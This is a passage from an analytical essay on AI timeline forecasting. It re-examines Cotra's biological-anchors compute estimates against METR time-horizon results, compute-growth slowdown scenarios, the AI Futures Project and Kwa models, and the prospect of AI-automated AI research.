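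These figures are rough. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The test set had only 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower limit.

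Anthropic hasn't published the training compute for either model. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is a useful comparison, although later models may have used more. Cotra's medium-horizon total is 60 million times that amount, but it is based on 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to adjust for improvements since then. At Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress, Grok 4's effective compute is about 1.2e29 FLOP, which is still about 250,000 times less than Cotra's total.

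Models are finishing day-long software projects after training with a few millionths of the compute that the medium-horizon hypothesis implied. This counts against the estimate because the hypothesis was partly a claim about how much training is needed to learn skills that take hours to exercise. Most of the models' training data also came with feedback on every token, as the short-horizon hypothesis assumed.

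METR's results don't refute the estimate, because METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, while a training horizon is the length of the tasks it learns from. Alexander confuses the two in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* when he says that METR's results rule out the anchor based on seconds. A model trained almost entirely on one-second tasks could still finish a twelve-hour task, which would be evidence for short training horizons.

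Cotra's 3e34 FLOP was an estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model, and the systems METR tested may fall well short of one. A system that succeeds 50% of the time on self-contained software tasks is far from able to replace a research department. Someone who thinks the last few abilities a transformative model needs will take the most compute can accept METR's numbers and keep the medium-horizon estimate.

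Network size accounts for more of the gap than horizon does. If Mistral Large 4's figures replace the brain's, the formula gives a median of about 2e25 FLOP for the short horizon and 2e28 for the medium horizon. Grok 4's physical compute lies between the two. The formula is therefore compatible with current systems when applied to a network the size of a current model, but far overshoots when applied to one larger than a brain.

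METR's results may also be evidence about the long-horizon hypothesis. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest measured time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result, she called that prediction much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours. She argued that tasks become easier to divide as they get longer. A programmer can't usefully hand each line of a one-hour bug fix to a different colleague, but a team can split a month-long project into separate parts, and almost has to split one that takes years. If she is right, an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with other agents managing the work.

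She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But to the extent it does, a transformative model doesn't have to train on year-long episodes, which weakens the case for the 1e38 total.

### Can AI learn an unfamiliar video game?

In 2020 Cotra estimated that training an agent to learn new games as fast as a person would cost roughly $200 million, and she gave this as the reason none existed. Two years later she said a model would change her mind about efficient learning if, after training on many games, it could learn to play an unseen one decently within a few hours.

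Models have since made a lot of progress on games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Anthropic's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. Cotra thinks 50 hours is close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that it is fairer to compare computation than time. She puts the child's brain at 1e15 FLOP/s and the model at perhaps 4e11 FLOP per token. At that rate, the child's brain would use 1.8e20 FLOP in 50 hours. The model would have to process 450 million tokens to use as much, or 2,500 per second for the full 50 hours.

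*Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released in 2026, is a better test of learning something new than *Pokémon*, whose games are decades old and have many guides online. In one project that Cotra cites, agents won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty but none of the 21 they played two levels higher, even with software built specially for the game. A top player with 50 hours of practice would do much better.

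ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closest to Cotra's test. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

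Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages what it remembers. That harness uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long contexts, while the lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The lower score is therefore the right one for comparing models. The higher score is relevant to whether a complete system can learn a game, since a person learning one also keeps track of what happened earlier.

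These results weaken the idea that fast learning requires enormous amounts of practice on long games. No company is known to have trained a model on the millions of years of play that Cotra's agent required. The results don't show that her $200 million figure was too high, since a general-purpose model can easily cost more than that to train. They also don't show that a model can keep learning for weeks, as a new employee does, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 are short.

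### Where the old totals survive

Some forecasting models still use compute requirements of the size Cotra proposed. GATE, an economic model of AI automation that Epoch AI released in 2025, sets the requirement for full automation at about 3e36 FLOP, between her medium-horizon and long-horizon medians. Automating all work is harder than building a transformative model, so a higher requirement is reasonable, but the gap between such totals and the compute used for today's systems deserves the same scrutiny here.

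AI Futures Project's model still uses effective compute, but it bases the requirement on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. It estimates how much effective compute it would take to build an automated coder, meaning an AI that a leading company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its human software engineers. This avoids Cotra's uncertainty about F, but someone still has to choose the time horizon at which a model counts as an automated coder. According to Alexander, the project's researchers guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to seriously speed up its own development, and the equivalent point on METR's scale might be quite different.

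## Why might the method still point to longer timelines?

The case for later dates doesn't need a precise anchor. If a transformative model has to practise on long episodes, and training compute rises with episode length, then developers whose model falls short after training on short feedback have to pay for training at the next horizon up. In Cotra's median estimates, each step up multiplies the compute by about 3,000. At fixed prices and with fixed algorithms, a $1 billion training run would become a $3 trillion one. An error in the brain estimate shifts her short, medium and long totals by the same factor, so a forecaster can learn something about the cost of failure even from a rough anchor.

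Karnofsky used this argument in 2021. He thought that if long-horizon tasks proved important, it was hard to imagine having enough compute for the training runs by 2036, and he had little sympathy for estimates above 50% for transformative AI by that year. Whether his conclusion still holds depends on how many years it takes for compute to grow by a factor of 3,000.

### Turning orders of magnitude into years

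The dates below are arithmetic on published figures, not anyone's forecast. They start from Grok 4's effective compute in mid-2025, which is about 1.2e29 FLOP if algorithms have improved threefold each year since 2020. Cotra's three medians are this far away:

- Short horizon, 1e31 FLOP: 1.9 orders of magnitude
- Medium horizon, 3e34 FLOP: 5.4 orders of magnitude
- Long horizon, 1e38 FLOP: 8.9 orders of magnitude

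In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, developers would reach the three totals in 2027, 2030 and 2034. Each step up in horizon would take about three and a half years, compared with a little over six at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Alexander says Cotra expected. Developers would reach even the long-horizon total before 2036, so Karnofsky's argument now holds only if growth slows.

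If growth continues at 10.7-fold until the end of 2028, effective compute will reach about 5e32 FLOP. That is above the short median but 1.8 orders of magnitude below the medium one and 5.3 below the long one. The table shows what happens if growth slows from 2029. In the last two rows, algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as compute growth, with both measured in orders of magnitude per year.

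| Yearly growth from 2029 | Effective compute | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10.7-fold | 2027 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Compute 2-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 6-fold | 2027 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Compute 2-fold, algorithms slow too | 3.6-fold | 2027 | 2032 | 2038 |
| Compute 1.25-fold, algorithms slow too | 1.5-fold | 2027 | 2038 | 2058 |

A moderate slowdown barely changes the medium date, because developers make most of the required progress before it starts. The long date is much more sensitive and moves by up to 25 years, but only if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

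All of these dates are based on the assumption that algorithmic gains measured on text prediction carry over fully to long-horizon training. Text prediction provides feedback with every token, so a better way to do it may be of little help to an agent that learns from one score after a month. If none of the gains carried over, and physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the dates would be 2033, 2039 and 2045. That is surely too pessimistic, since developers have also improved reinforcement learning, but the dates clearly depend heavily on this assumption.

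### Will compute growth slow?

Developers can increase the compute in their largest run by buying more chips, running them for longer, or taking chips from other work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. If the world's stock of chips grows at that rate and the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year, the run's share of the stock rises 1.44-fold each year, or about sixfold in five years. Developers can keep increasing that share for a while, but not indefinitely.

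Forecasters have expected growth in training compute to slow for some time. In an older projection, Epoch AI assumed that training compute, then doubling every six months, would eventually return to roughly its historical doubling time of 20 months. The researchers gave 75% weight to the fast trend lasting about eight more years, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18. Ignoring algorithmic progress, they projected that the largest training runs would pass Cotra's lowest anchor in 2030, the median anchor in 2046 and the highest in 2072. Their central estimate for the largest run in 2025 was about 8e25 FLOP. Grok 4 used roughly six times that, so the projection was too low within about three years, before any of the projected slowdowns would have begun.

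In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa assumes a milder slowdown. In his model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and doubles in 2030, after which its yearly growth falls gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. The third row of the table above is therefore close to the growth he expects in the early 2030s, while the last row applies his 2058 rate almost 30 years earlier.

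David Rein, also at METR, raised the same concern about time horizons in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said that exponential growth in money and compute might be driving the trend, and that developers could run into limits in the wider economy. He had been sceptical of plotting ability against calendar time, because the inputs seemed to depend on haphazard decisions by individual companies. The trend's regularity persuaded him to think of it as closer to an economic model than a benchmark result. If he is right, the trend should slow when growth in investment slows.

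### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn that idea into a model with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon and C is training compute. A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation describes how fast A improves. E is the compute a company uses for experiments, λ (lambda) measures how much running more experiments helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

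Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If experiments grow faster than ideas get harder to find, this ratio rises and algorithms improve faster, which makes the next ideas harder to find. Once the ratio stops changing, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that half of this adjustment takes only months at present rates. Compute growth then drives algorithmic progress, so the two aren't separate sources of progress.

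Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this can only happen if F is a power law. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute growth slows to half its rate, time horizon growth does too.

Whitfill and colleagues based their compute forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. In this scenario, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

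The model does not include researchers, human or artificial. It therefore rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecast applies only until such an acceleration starts. They also tried a version that includes human staff, but this made little difference, since halving the growth of compute still lowered the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the original model. Including AI researchers could have a large effect.

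Their starting trend is probably too slow as well. It has the time horizon doubling every seven months, but Rein told Filan in September 2025 that a four-month doubling had predicted results since 2024 much better. He had low confidence in this because it rests on 10 or 15 data points. At the time, he put the best models' time horizon at about two hours. A seven-month doubling would have raised that to a little over three hours five months later, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a lower confidence limit of 5.3.

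A faster start brings every date forward. But if time horizons began growing faster in 2024 and compute did not, the two growth rates aren't proportional, which is a problem for the theory. Kokotajlo suspects that the speed-up came from companies rapidly scaling reinforcement learning from a small base, which they can't keep doing once it takes up most of the training compute. Growth would then fall back towards its long-run average, which would partly preserve the forecast.

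### How much compute does a longer task take?

To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but not in algorithms. They used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each includes several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454. At that rate, ten times more compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer, and making the time horizon ten times longer takes about 160 times more compute.

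An informal comparison across different companies' models gives a much smaller number. It matches METR's task lengths with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ten times more compute goes with tasks about five times longer, so tasks ten times longer go with about 28 times more compute. The same method gives a factor of about 90 when limited to the four main GPT models up to GPT-4.

The comparison across companies doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, because models with more compute also tend to be newer. For example, Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. At 3.6-fold growth a year, compute takes 1.8 years to increase tenfold. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, they improve about sevenfold in that time, so effective compute rises about 72-fold. Raising 72 to the power 0.454 gives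 a time horizon seven times longer, not far from the fivefold increase in the informal fit.

The factors of 28 and 160 may describe the same process. The factor of 28 is the increase in physical compute needed if algorithms keep improving as they have, while 160 is the increase needed in effective compute. A forecaster who starts with 28 and then reduces it for further algorithmic gains counts those gains twice.

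Raising METR's time horizon from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours would be a 14-fold increase. With an exponent of 0.454, that requires about 330 times more effective compute. Counting from February 2026, developers would need about two and a half years to reach that level if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, and four and a half years if it grew 3.6-fold. These estimates don't show how long the training episodes have to be, because the time horizon measures only what a finished model can do.

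The exponent is uncertain because it comes from two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does. The curve also flattens somewhat for the largest models. When they included this flattening in the forecast, the delay to a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. This is the best support in their data for longer timelines, but it depends on a slight bend at the end of a short curve.

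The same data can be used to check the estimate of algorithmic progress. The growth in time horizons that doesn't come from compute must come from better algorithms, which implies algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year. This figure includes gains from reinforcement learning and other training after the model has learned to predict text, so it partly answers the objection to using a figure from text prediction. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so it is only weak evidence.

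### When compute passes an anchor and nothing happens

Suppose effective compute reaches one of Cotra's medians and no transformative model appears. A forecaster should then multiply each hypothesis's weight by the chance of this outcome if the hypothesis were true, and rescale the weights to add up to 100%.

In an invented example, the short and medium horizons each start with a weight of 40% and the long horizon with 20%, and available compute has reached the short-horizon median. Even if the short-horizon hypothesis is right, there is a 50% chance that the requirement is higher than the compute available, so its weight is halved before rescaling and the other two stay the same. But Cotra's definition gives researchers two to five years to make use of the compute. Allowing for that delay, the chance of seeing no transformative AI yet under this hypothesis might be 80% rather than 50%.

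| Hypothesis | Starting weight | If success should be immediate | If success takes years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Long horizon | 20% | 25% | 22% |

In both cases, the weights shift slightly towards the hypotheses that require more compute, which illustrates the argument for longer timelines. Ruling out the short-horizon hypothesis would require compute well beyond its median and several years of failure.

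That test hasn't taken place yet. On the trend above, effective compute in October 2026 is about a quarter of the short-horizon median.

The calculation should also include what models can do at a given level of compute. Suppose models are twice as likely to finish day-long projects if short-horizon training is enough as they are under either of the other two hypotheses. If they do finish such projects, doubling the short horizon's 25% and rescaling brings the weights back to 40%, 40% and 20%. A forecaster who counts only the failures will keep moving to later dates even while models are improving quickly.

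The example also omits the possibility that something other than compute is the constraint, such as a shortage of good training environments. Each anchor that developers pass without success should make this more likely. If so, the price of training at the next horizon is no longer a guide to when developers will overcome that constraint.

### Setting the requirement from time horizons

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its compute requirement on how METR's time horizon has grown with effective compute. It sets the time horizon that an automated coder would need, then extends the curve to find the effective compute at that point.

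The time horizon an AI would need is very uncertain. Kokotajlo asks whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last matters just as much. He and his colleagues expect that it is, since an AI that eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. If every doubling is equally hard, Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder is five years later, in 2034, or 2030 if the recent four-month doubling time continues.

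Kwa notes that changing this one setting can move the model's date from 2028 to 2049, and he thinks it unreasonable for a quantity as poorly defined as a time horizon to have that much effect. Cotra was uncertain about H because nobody knew how much more training a longer task requires. AI Futures Project has better data, but it faces much the same problem when it extends the curve from hours to months or years.

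Two of the project's researchers give forecasts that differ from their model's. In December 2025 Eli Lifland set his median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and leaves out data shortages. He left a 10% chance of a date after 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions, with a 6% chance that there is still no human-level AI in 2050.

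### Do developers have to pay for the next horizon?

If skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, developers don't necessarily have to train at the next horizon when a model fails at one. Earlier experiments give this some support, since models trained on shorter versions of a task often did better on longer ones. Kokotajlo accepts that future systems may train in environments with far longer horizons than today's. He still thinks it quite plausible that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research, because long episodes would be only part of a varied training mixture.

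Alexander gives another reason to doubt the long-horizon total. He wonders whether the average employee at an AI company stays for a year. If not, a succession of people who each stay less than a year already does valuable research, and a succession of models might do the same. This is a fair point about dividing the work, but the models would need some equivalent of a new employee's decades of experience and ability to ask colleagues why they made earlier decisions.

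The argument for longer timelines is strongest for skills that a developer can neither break into parts nor score along the way. The argument holds even if most skills transfer well, because if only 1% of episodes lasted a year, they would still account for most of the compute in Cotra's formula. However, the assumption that training must include hundreds of trillions of these episodes has weakened.

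### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues treat research as dependent on compute. If AI systems can replace much of the human work in research, algorithms might keep improving at the old rate or faster after compute growth slows.

There are signs that AI is already making AI researchers more productive. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

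Kwa's simpler timelines model includes both a compute slowdown and growing automation. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and doesn't use time horizons. Research output depends on human labour and compute, and people do only the tasks that AI can't. When AI does 99% of the work, each person's effort goes 100 times further. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

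Even in this model, research output depends more on compute than on labour. At the midpoints of Kwa's parameter ranges, making labour 100 times more productive raises output only about 2.6-fold, while 100 times more compute raises it about 24-fold. Automation makes up for part of a slowdown in compute growth, but his early date also depends on compute continuing to grow by a large factor into the 2030s.

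Acceleration could go further once AI systems do all of the research. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates about a 60% chance that software progress would then speed up over time. Its estimate depends on r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and Forethought's median is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. AI Futures Project studied the narrower question of whether better judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments could drive acceleration by itself, and found that it did in 38% of simulations.

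Forethought also estimates that software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI research is fully automated, before reaching its limits. Cotra's short and long medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, so if these estimates are roughly right, better software could cover most or all of that distance with hardly any growth in hardware. Forethought says the estimates rely considerably on guesswork. They also apply only after AI has automated the research, which is much of what Cotra's 2022 definition of a transformative model required.

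The two sides disagree most about what limits algorithmic progress. If new algorithms need ever larger experiments, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, a compute slowdown delays algorithmic progress too. But if progress depends mostly on having more and better researchers, the slowdown matters much less once AI can do their work.

### Anchors as upper limits

Karnofsky has another reason not to read the high anchors as predictions of a late date. He thinks transformative AI almost certainly won't come from the kind of run Cotra describes, in which developers train a single huge model by blind trial and error on the hardest tasks. He expects narrow systems to become profitable first, bringing in money, attention and data about how people use them, until some combination of systems can automate enough of science. He therefore treats the year when developers can afford a brute-force run as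 an upper limit. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that Cotra's report is also framed this way.

In 2021 he turned this into rough probabilities. He gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, when developers could pay for what he considered absurdly large training runs, and a two-in-three chance by 2100. For 2036 he said only that the chance was at least 10%. He could sympathise with estimates of 40% or 50% for 2036 and 25% to 75% for 2060, but not with much outside those limits.

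Under this reading, a high anchor is no reason to expect a long wait. If the long-horizon total is 1e38 FLOP, AI should probably arrive by the time effective compute reaches that level, but the anchor doesn't indicate how much earlier it might come. Faster growth in effective compute also makes that date earlier. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute passes even the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP in 2037. If compute only doubles each year from 2029 and algorithmic progress slows with it, effective compute passes 1e41 FLOP in 2043, still well before Karnofsky's 2060.

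The limit is soft, as Karnofsky says. Developers might have enough compute but lack the right data and environments, or find that even large amounts of trial and error don't teach a model certain tasks. Much of his confidence in 2060 also came from people having 40 years to solve such problems. If compute reaches the same totals in 10 or 15 years, developers will have far less time to solve them, so the earlier date deserves less confidence than he gave to 2060.
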